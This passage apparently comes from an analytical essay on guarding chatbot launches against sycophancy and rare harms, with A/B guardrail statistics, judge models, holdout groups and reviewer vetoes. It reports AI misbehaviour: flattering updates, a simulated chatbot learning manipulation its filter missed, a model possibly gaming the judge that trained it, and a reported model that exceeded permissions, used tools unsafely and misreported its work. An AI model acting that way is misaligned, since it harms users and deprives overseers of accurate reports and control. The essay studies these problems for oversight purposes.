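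In one respect, A/B tests should work better for chatbots than for social media. Political parties adapted their posts to Facebook's ranking, and those posts reached people in every experimental group. A chatbot company produces all the replies itself, so much less of the effect spills over between groups. Some still does, as when ChatGPT users compared HH's compliments online after the launch, but those comparisons came mostly after the test had ended.

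Bing's experience is most useful for chatbots when people have a task to complete. A company can sometimes tell whether the task was completed, for example by checking that code passes its tests or that a hotel has the reservation. It could then try to reduce the number of messages per completed task, as Kohavi and colleagues wanted to reduce the number of queries. This measure would apply to many conversations on Claude.ai, since people often use it for software development.

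Checking for success is even more important for a chatbot than for a search engine. Users can usually recognise bad search results and search again, but a chatbot's fluent, false answer can leave them satisfied after one message. In the simulated bookings, a chatbot that falsely announced a reservation would have looked quicker than one that admitted the failure and discussed alternatives. Counting messages alone would favour the false announcement, but checking the hotel's records would show that there was no reservation.

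The long experiments at YouTube and Facebook suggest that a more honest chatbot could also lose a short test but bring more people back later. A user who keeps getting wrong answers at work will probably notice in time. Flattery differs from clickbait, though, because users aren't disappointed within seconds and may never be. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, people still preferred the sycophantic chatbot after three weeks. Three weeks is too short to rule out a reversal like the one Facebook saw after two years, but the result gives a company little reason to expect one.

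Asking users what they really want can also mislead. In Milli and colleagues' study of Twitter, participants would have removed much of the anger from their feeds but kept the attacks on their opponents. Likewise, when Ibrahim and colleagues let people choose between three chatbots, the one that agreed with them was the most popular. A chatbot company that relied on a survey might therefore drop guilt-tripping goodbyes, which annoy people, but keep the agreement because users like it.

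When people who believed the Earth is flat gave high ratings to videos that agreed with them, YouTube let evaluators overrule those ratings. A chatbot company could do the same for claims that experts can check. A conversation about a quarrel between two sisters would be much harder to evaluate, because the evaluator, like the chatbot, would have heard only one sister's side.

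## Adding guardrail metrics to the test

After withdrawing the April 2025 update, OpenAI wrote that its A/B tests "didn't have the right signals" to show how sycophantic the new version was. A guardrail metric can add such a signal, for example the share of conversations in which the chatbot flatters users at their expense. The company decides how much this share may rise, and launches the new version only if the A/B test rules out a larger increase.

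### Ruling out harm

Let $p_C$ be the share of conversations that the company flags as harmful in the control arm, and $p_T$ the share in the test arm. The margin $\varepsilon$ is the largest increase the company will accept. The test starts from the assumption that the new version is too harmful and looks for evidence against it:

$$H_0: p_T - p_C \ge \varepsilon \qquad \text{against} \qquad H_1: p_T - p_C < \varepsilon.$$

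With $n$ conversations in each arm and observed shares $\hat{p}_T$ and $\hat{p}_C$, the new version passes if

$$\hat{p}_T - \hat{p}_C + 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}_T(1-\hat{p}_T)+\hat{p}_C(1-\hat{p}_C)}{n}} < \varepsilon.$$

The left side is the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the increase. A version that is worse by exactly $\varepsilon$ has a 2.5% chance of passing. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test.

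It is easy to confuse with a weaker check, which blocks a version only if harm has increased significantly. Suppose the company flags one conversation in 1,000 in both arms, and the margin is 0.1 per 1,000. The result then depends on the size of the test:

| Conversations per arm | 95% interval for the change, per 1,000 | Significant increase? | Passes the guardrail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | −0.88 to +0.88 | No | No |
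| 100,000 | −0.28 to +0.28 | No | No |
| 2,000,000 | −0.06 to +0.06 | No | Yes |

In the smallest test, harm could have almost doubled without the company noticing. A team has a reason to run small tests if it may launch whenever it finds no significant increase in harm, and a guardrail gives it a reason to run large ones instead.

The right margin depends on how serious the harm is, so statistics can't determine it. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, a margin of 0.1 flagged conversations per 1,000 allows 10,000 more of them daily. That may be acceptable if the harm is an undeserved compliment, but not if it is encouragement to stop taking medication. A margin of zero would be too strict for most purposes, because the test would have to show that each new version was less harmful than the last. A version that was equally harmful but much more useful would nearly always fail.

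### How large the test has to be

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from $p_1$ to $p_2$ at the two-sided 5% level, each arm needs about

$$n = (1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

conversations. For the guardrail, the company needs enough conversations to rule out that rise when nothing has really changed. The formula is the same except that both terms in the numerator use $p_1$. If the company normally flags one conversation in 1,000, the results are:

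| Rise in flagged conversations | Needed to detect it | Needed to rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 2 per 1,000 | 23,500 per arm | 15,700 per arm |
| From 1 to 1.1 per 1,000 | 1.65 million per arm | 1.57 million per arm |

The second rise is a tenth of the first, so it takes nearly a hundred times as many conversations to rule out.

These figures assume that every conversation is independent, but someone who has one troubling conversation is more likely to have another. If each user has $m$ conversations and the correlation between them is $\rho$, the required number grows by a factor of

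$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

With ten conversations per user and a correlation of 0.05, this factor is 1.45. Detecting a doubling then takes about 34,000 conversations per arm, and detecting a 10% increase takes about 2.4 million. Both numbers are higher if a few users account for much of the use.

A company with 100 million conversations a day and 10% of traffic in each arm would have 2.4 million conversations per arm within hours. With the same split, a company with 50,000 conversations a day would need 480 days to collect that many, although it could detect a doubling of the harm rate within a week. Small companies can therefore use this kind of guardrail only for common harms or large increases.

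### When there are many guardrails

A harmless version can fail a guardrail by chance, and each guardrail the company adds makes it more likely that the version will fail at least one. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024) work out the consequences for Spotify in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*. If a harmless version has an 80% chance of passing each guardrail, and the guardrails are independent, its chance of passing all $G$ of them is $0.8^G$.

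| Number of guardrails | Chance that a harmless version passes all | Power each needs for 80% overall | Increase in test size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | none |
| 3 | 51% | 93.3% | 1.5 times |
| 5 | 33% | 96% | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11% | 98% | 2.1 times |

The third column is calculated with their correction. The company accepts an overall chance $\beta$ of wrongly blocking a good version, here 20%, and allows each of the $G$ guardrails only $\beta/G$. If the new version must also improve a main metric, the divisor is $G+1$. With ten guardrails, the company can avoid most of the wrongly blocked launches by roughly doubling the size of the test.

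Adding guardrails doesn't make it easier for a harmful version to get through, because a version that breaches one guardrail's margin still has to pass that guardrail's test. Schultzberg and colleagues therefore leave the significance level of each guardrail unchanged. They use a stricter level for the main metrics when there are several and an improvement in any one is enough, because each is another chance to succeed by luck.

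Spotify also checks whether metrics get significantly worse. In one of the paper's examples, an experiment aims to increase the minutes of music people play, with podcast minutes as the guardrail. Spotify would not ship the change if either measure fell significantly, or if the app crashed for significantly more users. It also checks that the experiment is sound, for instance that the two groups have the planned sizes.

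These checks can block good versions too. If a company ran ten independent checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, 40% of harmless versions would set off at least one ($1-0.95^{10}$). Schultzberg and colleagues avoid this by dividing a fixed overall false alarm rate among the checks.

Guardrails that measure similar things are less of a problem because they tend to pass and fail together. Sycophancy and emotional reliance on the chatbot, for example, would probably be correlated. But a company would still do better to choose a few guardrails for the harms it cares most about than to add every measure it can calculate.

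### Grading live conversations with a judge model

The most direct guardrail against flattery is the share of live responses that are sycophantic. Companies can't pay people to read millions of responses, so they have a judge model grade a random sample from each arm. OpenAI used live traffic this way for GPT-5.

When the harm is rare, a judge model's mistakes also make the test need far more conversations. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, and the judge catches 90% of harmful conversations but also flags one harmless conversation in 200. It will flag 0.59% of all conversations, and most of those will be false alarms. If the true rate of harm doubles, the flagged share rises only to 0.68%. Detecting that change takes about 124,000 conversations per arm, compared with 23,500 for a perfect judge. Having people or a better model recheck the flagged conversations would remove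 many of the false alarms.

A larger test doesn't correct a judge's bias towards one version. A new chatbot might drop the compliments but still approve of bad plans in a calm, balanced tone that the judge grades as objective. Measured sycophancy would then fall without any change in actual sycophancy. In Anthropic's analysis of Claude, adding a phrase such as "but you know best" sometimes changed the judge's grade. A company should therefore check the judge against human graders on conversations from both versions, not just once when it builds the judge.

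Human graders are not always right either. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that humans agreed with a fact-checking model on 75% of claims. When researchers examined the disagreements, they found that the model tended to identify more of the errors correctly than the humans did. The researchers could judge who was right by looking up the facts, which they can't do for a conversation about a marriage.

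Privacy limits this kind of checking, since people may not want a company's staff to read what they told a chatbot about their health. In 2026 OpenAI removed identifying details from the traffic it used to estimate rates of prohibited content for GPT-5.5. This protects users, but it could make it harder to follow the same person across conversations or ask a month later how the advice turned out. A company could ask some users for permission to do these things. Those who agreed might differ from the rest, so the company would have to treat their results as a check on the judge rather than as an estimate for all users.

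### A scale for sycophancy

A judge that simply answers "sycophantic" or "not sycophantic" has to decide what the word means. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, developed a more precise measure for conversations that have no correct answer. They started with 30 statements about a chatbot's behaviour and reduced them to eight over three studies, in which a total of 877 people read conversations and rated the chatbot. The eight statements fall into three groups:

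- **Uncritical agreement:** the chatbot supported the user's viewpoint, didn't disagree and didn't question the user's assumptions.
- **Obsequiousness:** it flattered excessively, seemed eager to please and tried to get into the user's good graces.
- **Excitement:** it was enthusiastic about the conversation and seemed excited to engage with the user.

Raters score each statement from 1 to 5, and the overall score is the average. In one study, chatbots told to be sycophantic averaged 4.09, while those told to challenge the user averaged 2.70. Rehani and colleagues then had three language models apply the scale to 838 conversations. All three gave the sycophantic chatbots higher scores, by 4.5 to 5.1 standard deviations.

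This shows that judge models can tell extremes apart. Two versions of a product are usually much more alike, and Rehani and colleagues didn't test whether the models could detect smaller differences. Each model also rated each conversation only once, so it is unclear how much its scores would vary with repeated ratings. The paper is inconsistent about which models it used, naming older versions in the discussion than in the description of the method.

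Raters who saw more obsequiousness in the chatbot trusted it less and were less interested in using it, while those who saw more excitement trusted it more and were more interested. Uncritical agreement was almost unrelated to trust or interest.

Because the overall score combines all three, a guardrail on it could miss an increase in agreement. Suppose a new version scores a full point lower on both excitement statements and 0.6 points higher on all three agreement statements. The overall score could improve slightly, from 3.00 to 2.975 (lower is better), even though the chatbot agrees with people much more. The company could catch this by setting a separate margin for agreement.

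Even then, the scale doesn't separate deserved agreement from undeserved agreement. A chatbot that supports someone's correct decision to leave a violent partner would score high on that part. Asking the same question from opposing sides would show the difference, but this works only with test questions, because live conversations include only one side.

Outsiders rated these conversations. This could be an advantage for a guardrail because, as Rehani and colleagues point out, sycophancy may be less visible to the person receiving it.

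### Asking later and checking results

A company can also wait to ask users about the chatbot's advice until they know how it turned out. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) proposes measuring a recommender system by what users want on reflection. Platforms could learn this by asking people directly for their preferences, using surveys, or relying on signals that take deliberate effort. A chatbot company could randomly sample conversations in which people asked for advice, then ask those users a month later whether they had followed the advice, what had happened, and whether they regretted it.

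The questions have to be about results, as they were when Liang and colleagues showed raters the outcome of a simulated purchase. Asking people later whether they liked the chatbot would probably still favour flattery, which participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' study preferred even after three weeks.

A regret survey also needs many answers. If 10% of users normally regret following the advice, ruling out a rise of one percentage point takes about 14,000 answers per arm. If only 5% of people respond, the company has to contact more than 280,000 users in each arm. Even with random assignment, the comparison can be biased if the new version influences who responds. People who quit after bad advice may ignore the survey, so the more harmful version could end up with happier respondents. The company should also contact people who have left, and report the response rate in each arm.

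When the company can check the result itself, as with code or hotel bookings, it could use the share of tasks that succeed as the guardrail metric, without asking users. But sycophancy does much of its damage in conversations where there is nothing to check, such as those about a quarrel.

### Separate results for heavy and vulnerable users

A guardrail on the average can miss harm to a small group, especially when the judge often raises false alarms. In the example of the imperfect judge, suppose that all the harm occurs in the 2% of conversations that involve vulnerable users, and that 5% of those conversations are harmful. If the company examines only this group, a doubling of the harm raises the flagged share from 5.0% to 9.5%. Detecting that increase takes about 520 of the group's conversations in each arm, so each arm needs about 26,000 conversations in total. Detecting the same doubling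 with the average would take 124,000.

The company has to define heavy users by their behaviour from before the test. If it defines them by how much they write during the test, a more engaging version will turn some moderate users into heavy ones. The heavy users in the two arms will then no longer be similar, and comparing them can make the more engaging version look better or worse than it is.

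Old logs show who the heavy users are, but the company would have to guess from private conversations who is lonely, addicted or becoming delusional. A list of such people would be dangerous if it leaked. As a compromise, the company could have a model assign the labels, keep only the totals for each arm, and then delete the individual labels. Mistaken labels would weaken the comparison but not bias it, as long as they were based on conversations from before the test.

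### What users learn over several months

Some effects of a chatbot appear only after people change their habits. Users might learn to check its answers, or start asking it about every decision. Google faced a similar problem with ads on its search pages, where people gradually learn to ignore poor ads or give more attention to good ones.

*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains why running an A/B test for longer is not enough to measure how users learn to respond to a change. The immediate effect of the change varies with the season and with other updates, and this variation can hide a much smaller learned effect. Google therefore adds a period after the test in which both groups get the same version. Any remaining difference in behaviour must come from what the groups experienced during the test.

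A chatbot company could do the same by giving one group the new version and another the old one for three months, then giving everyone the old one for a week. If the first group asked the chatbot to settle more personal conflicts that week than the second group did, the new version would have made people more reliant on the chatbot.

Google also has a way to measure user learning while the test is still running. Each day, it gives the new version to a fresh random set of users who otherwise get the old one, and compares them with users who have had the new version since the test began. Both groups see the same thing that day, so a difference in their behavior shows what the second group has learned. For ten changes to Google's ads, the learned effect leveled off along roughly the same exponential curve.

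These studies usually took about three months. Partly because of their results, Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business. Short tests might have supported showing more ads.

The method is harder to apply to chatbots with memory. If the chatbot remembers months of earlier conversations, two groups using the same version don't get the same treatment, because its memories of each group differ. Turning memory off during the comparison would solve this but could change how people behave. People might also notice if the chatbot's personality changed for a day, whereas few would notice a different arrangement of ads.

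Some companies keep a holdout group, a small set of users who get none of the changes the company is testing. Collis explains in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that platforms such as Facebook run thousands of A/B tests a day and use a holdout group to measure the tests' combined effect over a longer period.

A holdout group would also reveal increases in harm that build up over several updates. If the margin allows each update to raise harm by 10%, eight updates could more than double it ($1.1^8 \approx 2.14$). The company could also compare each new version's rate of harm with a fixed baseline, such as the rate at the start of the year.

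Keeping thousands of people on an old chatbot deprives them of real improvements and perhaps safety fixes. The company could limit this by giving the holdout group new knowledge and safety training but none of the changes trained on user approval, although it would have to train and maintain a separate model. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* notes that relying on a long experiment means assuming its measurements represent the real long-term effect. But people leave during a long experiment, and if the new version drives away the users it harms, the results from those who remain could make it look harmless.

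### What OpenAI has published

The GPT-5 system card of August 2025 reports an unusually direct measurement of sycophancy in A/B tests. In early tests, GPT-5's standard model gave sycophantic responses 69% less often than GPT-4o among free users and 75% less often among paying users. On fixed sets of messages, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy, GPT-5's standard model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040, with lower scores being better.

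These are large reductions, and GPT-5 would presumably have passed a guardrail on sycophancy easily. But OpenAI gives only the relative change, which could mean that sycophantic responses fell from 10% with GPT-4o to about 3% with GPT-5, or from 1% to about 0.3%. The card also doesn't give the number of responses or a confidence interval.

OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when training GPT-5. This is a sensible way to reduce sycophancy, but it makes the measurement less reliable if the same or a similar judge graded the live responses. The model could have learned to avoid only the forms of flattery that the judge detects, much as the chatbot in Williams and colleagues' simulations learned manipulation that its filter missed. A company could keep a second measure, such as human grades or a regret survey, out of training.

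OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card from August, describes an adjustment to a measure that a model could exploit. HealthBench Professional, which tests chatbots on questions from clinicians, can favour long answers, so OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 6.9 points higher than GPT-5.3 Instant before the adjustment and 5.5 points higher after it, so about a fifth of the improvement was due to length. A similar correction could stop a chatbot from improving its sycophancy score merely by adding a polite objection to every answer.

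In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI wrote that another harm, emotional dependency, was difficult to evaluate, partly because it appeared to be rare. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025) describes an update made with the help of more than 170 mental health experts. The company reported that the update reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65–80%.

Most results in system cards don't come from A/B tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains that system cards describe offline evaluations unless they state otherwise. For mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, OpenAI now has a model play a difficult user in a long conversation and checks every reply. This can expose problems that only a very large A/B test would find, but it can't show how often real users encounter them.

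OpenAI has started to compare evidence from simulated conversations with evidence from live users. In its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026), the company says it reviewed safety during experiments on live users and saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. Scores for emotional reliance had fallen in the simulated conversations, but not significantly.

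The August update was a harder case. In the simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of acceptable replies fell from 96.7% for the June version to 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The decline was statistically significant. Unacceptable replies became three times as common, though their share was still below the May version's 14.8%. OpenAI again reported seeing no increase in live experiments and released the update, saying it would keep monitoring and investigate the disparity.

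Both results could be correct. OpenAI built the simulated conversations to be difficult, so a weakness that appears there may rarely matter in ordinary use. Its live tests could also have been large enough to detect a serious problem. If one live conversation in 10,000 normally contained an unacceptable reply about self-harm, detecting a threefold increase would take about 80,000 conversations per arm, which is very few for ChatGPT.

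But failing to find an increase doesn't rule one out, and the section on these evaluations doesn't give a margin or the size of the live test. The August card also has no section on sycophancy, so readers can't compare the new models with GPT-5 on the measure that OpenAI introduced after the April 2025 failure. To show that the update would have passed a guardrail, OpenAI would need to publish the rate of unacceptable replies in each arm, the number of conversations and users, and the largest increase it had decided beforehand to tolerate.

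## Letting human reviewers block a launch

A guardrail metric covers only the harms that a company has thought to measure. People who talk with a chatbot or read its conversations can notice faults that nobody has built a test for. In April 2025 OpenAI had no metric for sycophancy, but some of its testers sensed that something was wrong with HH. A company can let this kind of judgment, known as qualitative review, block a launch even when users' ratings are good. OpenAI promised to do so after it withdrew HH.

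### What OpenAI promised

In its post of 2 May 2025, OpenAI promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch. Problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality could now block an update, and the company committed to act on qualitative signals "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also said that hands-on testing should count for more before any users get a model, which would include users in an A/B test. In some cases it would add an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers try a new version before launch and give direct feedback.

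This changed OpenAI's stated policy. Until then, the company had used its evaluations of hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block launches. But OpenAI didn't say in the post who must give the approval or how serious a concern has to be to block a launch. A company could technically keep such a promise by holding a meeting before each launch and approving every one.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

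OpenAI promised in its first post to let users choose from several default personalities, and by November 2025 they could pick "candid", "quirky" or "friendly", according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI also kept its promise to test for sycophancy, at least for GPT-5.

OpenAI's promise to block launches is much harder to check. The company doesn't appear to have announced that reviewers stopped any ChatGPT update that had done well in an A/B test, or to have said whether it ever ran the alpha phase. Its silence is only weak evidence that no launch was blocked, because a company has little reason to publicise a version it never released.

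The closest public case is the August 2026 update, which OpenAI released even though its simulated conversations about self-harm and its live experiments gave conflicting results. The promise was about this kind of conflict, although the warning came from automated grading rather than from reviewers.

OpenAI's later models seem safer. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* describes two independent studies. Researchers from the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, and the nonprofit lab Transluce found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce delusional beliefs or encourage unhealthy dependence. Better training could explain these improvements even if no reviewer ever blocked a launch.

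### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. Most of what is public comes from an interview that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave to the Wall Street Journal. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the Wall Street Journal did not identify.

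Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes continued projects without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave users inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It had also become less likely to stop before finishing a difficult task. Jain described this as a trade-off, since a model that pushes through obstacles may also push past the limits a user has set.

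The decision fits one part of the 2025 promises, because OpenAI stopped a launch because of deceptive behaviour. But the reports attribute the decision to internal alignment tests, and none mentions an A/B test or a reviewer's impression, so it is not a known case of reviewers overruling good ratings. Users might well have liked the model, since it finished more tasks and sometimes misreported its work, but this is a guess.

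OpenAI also made the Astra decision in unusual circumstances. Its agents had broken into the developer platform Hugging Face in July, and the company had just paused much of its work with tool-using models. Releasing a model that exceeded its authority would have been clearly risky. An overly flattering chatbot looks far less dangerous at launch, so the Astra decision is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do with one.

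### How other developers review their products

Informal reviews are common among developers who build products on language models. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), an interview study of such developers, found that some use a "vibe check" to decide what to measure later in a structured test. Others consult subject experts throughout development. One team had interior designers score its system's answers for accuracy, using a platform built by an intern.

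No interviewee reported running large general benchmarks on a finished product, and none had automated tests as reliable as they wanted. The study also found that talking to users could reveal where their expectations differed from the developers', which thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings can't show.

These developers use reviews mainly to find problems. Letting a reviewer block a launch is a bigger step, because the developer has to trust the reviewer's judgment over other evidence. Much less is publicly known about whether OpenAI's competitors give anyone this power.

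### From taste to evidence

A colleague who says a chatbot feels off is easy to overrule unless they can support the objection with a written standard, a fair comparison and examples.

In April 2025, OpenAI's written standard, the Model Spec, already contained the words "don't be sycophantic", as Georgetown Law points out. But two reviewers can accept that rule and still disagree about whether an affectionate reply breaks it. A more useful principle describes something they can look for, such as "if the user's plan has a serious flaw, the reply mentions it". Reviewers can answer yes or no for each conversation, and the company can see how often they agree.

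Reviewers also need to ask the kinds of questions users ask. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) defines vibe-testing as people adapting both what they ask a model and how they judge its answers. The researchers automated this with a system that turns a description of a user into a profile, rewrites benchmark questions as that user might ask them, and compares two models on the qualities that user cares about.

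A company could use such profiles to test its chatbot with questions that people unlike its staff might ask, such as a lonely teenager or a man going through a divorce. It should judge the answers by the written principles, not by the preferences in the profile. If the teenager wants constant agreement, a comparison based on those preferences would favour the more sycophantic version.

Reviewers should compare the old and new versions blind, reading conversations side by side, without labels and in random order, and give their verdict before learning the A/B results. Suppose they find the new version more sycophantic in 65 of 100 pairs. If there were no difference, they would choose it in about 50, with a standard error of 5, so 65 is three standard errors above chance. This assumes that the verdicts are independent, so the pairs shouldn't all come from one reviewer or one topic. A hundred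 pairs can therefore provide fairly strong evidence for a suspicion about a common behavior.

To find rare faults, reviewers should read more conversations on the topics where faults are most common. In Anthropic's data, about one conversation in 1,300 carried a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, so someone who read 200 random conversations would have a 14% chance of seeing one. But about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, so 200 of those would contain about 16. Reviewers should also read long conversations to the end. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, and Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist at Stanford whose team tested GPT-5, found that the model could not recognise harmful patterns that developed over many exchanges.

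Companies can't freely read such conversations, but volunteers in an alpha phase could give permission. They could also compare experiences, as users did after HH's launch. Volunteers would probably be more enthusiastic about chatbots than most users, so they would be more useful for finding faults than for estimating how common those faults are.

Reviewers can also test sensitive topics by posing as a vulnerable user. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, did this around 2020, before ChatGPT existed. She asked the company's technology about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She found this without having to wait for usage data or for a real person to be harmed.

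At least some reviewers should work outside the team that builds the product. The Model Behavior team, which objected to HH, had spent years making ChatGPT warmer, so it was partly judging its own work. It spotted the problem anyway, but a team reviewing its own work might overlook a gradual change it had helped to make. Outside specialists can also see things that model designers can't. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI recently consulted more than 80 licensed mental health experts. They helped it design a test of whether a chatbot asks the right questions and recognises urgency, but helping to design a test doesn't give them a say over a launch.

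A company should record each objection with the conversations that prompted it, the principle they break and an estimate of how serious the problem is. OpenAI and its employees still disagree about whether anyone flagged HH's sycophancy before the launch, and a written record would have settled this. Such a record would also let a company check later which reviewers had been right.

The company could name one person who may launch despite a reviewer's objection, and require that person to write down why. This would keep one nervous reviewer from controlling the product without letting any meeting overrule a veto, which would reduce it to advice. The person with this authority shouldn't also be responsible for a growth target, because they would be held accountable for a delay immediately but perhaps never for harm to users.

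### When an objection should stop a launch

Reviewers will sometimes be wrong, so a company has to decide how much a flag (a reviewer's formal objection) should count. Take 1,000 updates, of which 5% have a serious hidden fault. Suppose that reviewers flag 60% of the faulty updates and 10% of the sound ones:

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 95 | 125 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 855 | 875 |
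| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Reviewers are six times as likely to flag a faulty update as a sound one. Even so, only 30 of the 125 flagged updates (24%) have a serious fault, so most flags are false alarms.

Blocking can still be right. Let $q$ be the chance that a flagged update is faulty, $L$ the cost of launching a faulty update and $D$ the cost of delaying a sound one. Launching has an expected cost of $qL$ and blocking has an expected cost of $(1-q)D$, so the company should block if

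$$\frac{L}{D} > \frac{1-q}{q}.$$

With $q=0.24$, the right side is about 3.2. If launching a faulty update does more than 3.2 times as much harm as delaying a sound one, the company should act on the flag, even though it is probably a false alarm.

A good A/B result seems like a reason to dismiss the reviewers. Whether it is one depends on what kind of fault they suspect. Let $\pi$ be the share of updates that are faulty, $s$ the share of faulty updates that reviewers flag, $f$ the share of sound ones they flag, and $w$ how many times as often faulty updates win an A/B test as sound ones do. For an update that reviewers flagged and that won its test,

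$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{s}{f} \times w.$$

If faulty updates win twice as often as sound ones because flattery attracts users, $w$ is 2 and the chance of a fault rises from 24% to 39%. A good test result should then make the company more worried. If users dislike the suspected fault, such as confusing explanations, faulty updates might win only half as often, and the chance of a fault falls to 14%.

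| What the company knows | Chance of a serious fault | Block if $L/D$ is above |
|---|---|---|
| No flag | 2.3% | 43 |
| Flag | 24% | 3.2 |
| Flag and A/B win, faulty updates win twice as often | 39% | 1.6 |
| Flag and A/B win, faulty updates win half as often | 14% | 6.3 |
| Flag from reviewers who object to 30% of sound updates | 9.5% | 9.5 |

This is another reason to record why reviewers object. An A/B win doesn't answer the objection that a chatbot is "too eager to validate the user", because that fault could have caused the win. The win is better evidence against an objection like "the explanations are hard to follow", since users would probably have noticed that problem. The calculation for an A/B win assumes that faulty updates win equally often whether or not reviewers flag them. If the most flattering versions are both the easiest for reviewers to spot and the most popular with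 users, a flagged update that wins is even more worrying than the calculation suggests.

The harm from a delay also varies. Holding back a small improvement for two weeks while specialists investigate one complaint does little harm, so a company could treat a flag as the start of a short hold rather than a permanent ban. But some delays harm users. If reviewers had held back GPT-5 because it seemed cold, people with delusions would have kept talking to GPT-4o, which was more likely to agree with them.

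### Why reviewers can also mislead

The percentages in this example are invented, and a company would find it hard to learn the real ones from its own launches. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. At that pace, if 5% of updates were faulty, it would see one faulty update every four years on average and would need decades to learn what share its reviewers catch.

It could learn faster by testing the reviewers. Some of the blind pairs could contain two conversations with the same version, to show how often reviewers see a difference that isn't there. Others could include HH, or the current model with an instruction to flatter users slightly more. If reviewers caught 18 of 30 such versions, the 95% interval for their true detection rate would run from about 42% to 78%. Even across that wide range, the ratio at which blocking a flagged update becomes worthwhile only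 falls from 4.5 to 2.4. A rise in false alarms from 10% to 30% would triple the ratio, so the false alarm rate is more important to measure. Real faults may be harder to spot than planted ones.

Reviewers' tastes are another source of error. People who design chatbots may dislike exclamation marks more than most users do, and they may share an education and a sense of humour that most users don't. OpenAI acknowledged that a single default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users. A reviewer who blocks an update merely for being too cheerful could be accused of paternalism. Requiring every objection to cite a written principle would exclude many complaints about style, though the principles would still be influenced by the tastes of whoever wrote them.

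Reviewers can also favor a chatbot because it is friendly or flattering. When OpenAI gave outside testers early access to ChatGPT's more humanlike voice mode in 2024, the testers thanked it more often and told it "I'll miss you" when testing ended. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, the sycophantic chatbot was the most popular of three, and reviewers are unlikely to be immune to flattery. Reading other people's conversations may protect them somewhat, because the praise isn't meant for them.

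A veto could also make flattery harder to see if engineers revise a version only until reviewers stop complaining. *GPT-5s are alive*, a commentary on the GPT-5 system card, describes subtler sycophancy as a large short-term improvement but expresses concern that people will stop noticing it.

A faulty version can pass review if a team keeps resubmitting it, even unchanged. If each review has an independent 60% chance of catching the fault, the version has a 78% chance of passing at least one of three reviews ($1-0.6^3$). Earlier objections should therefore stay on the record when a team resubmits a version, and the team should have to show what it changed.

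Commercial pressure, such as OpenAI's growth target of October 2025, is harder to eliminate by design. Reviewers may stop objecting if managers overrule them often enough, and the lack of objections will look like a sign that the product has improved. A company could watch for this by continuing to plant faulty versions among the ones it gives reviewers and checking whether they still object.

Even skilled and independent reviewers can read only a small part of what a chatbot writes. If a fault appears in one in 50 of the conversations they choose, they have an 87% chance of seeing it at least once in 100 conversations. If it appears in one in 1,000, the chance is less than 10%. Reviewers could easily have found HH's lavish praise, but they would probably miss a model that manipulated only 2% of its users, like the one in Williams and colleagues' simulation, unless they knew where to look.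 Once a reviewer finds one troubling conversation and describes the fault, a judge model can search millions of others for it.
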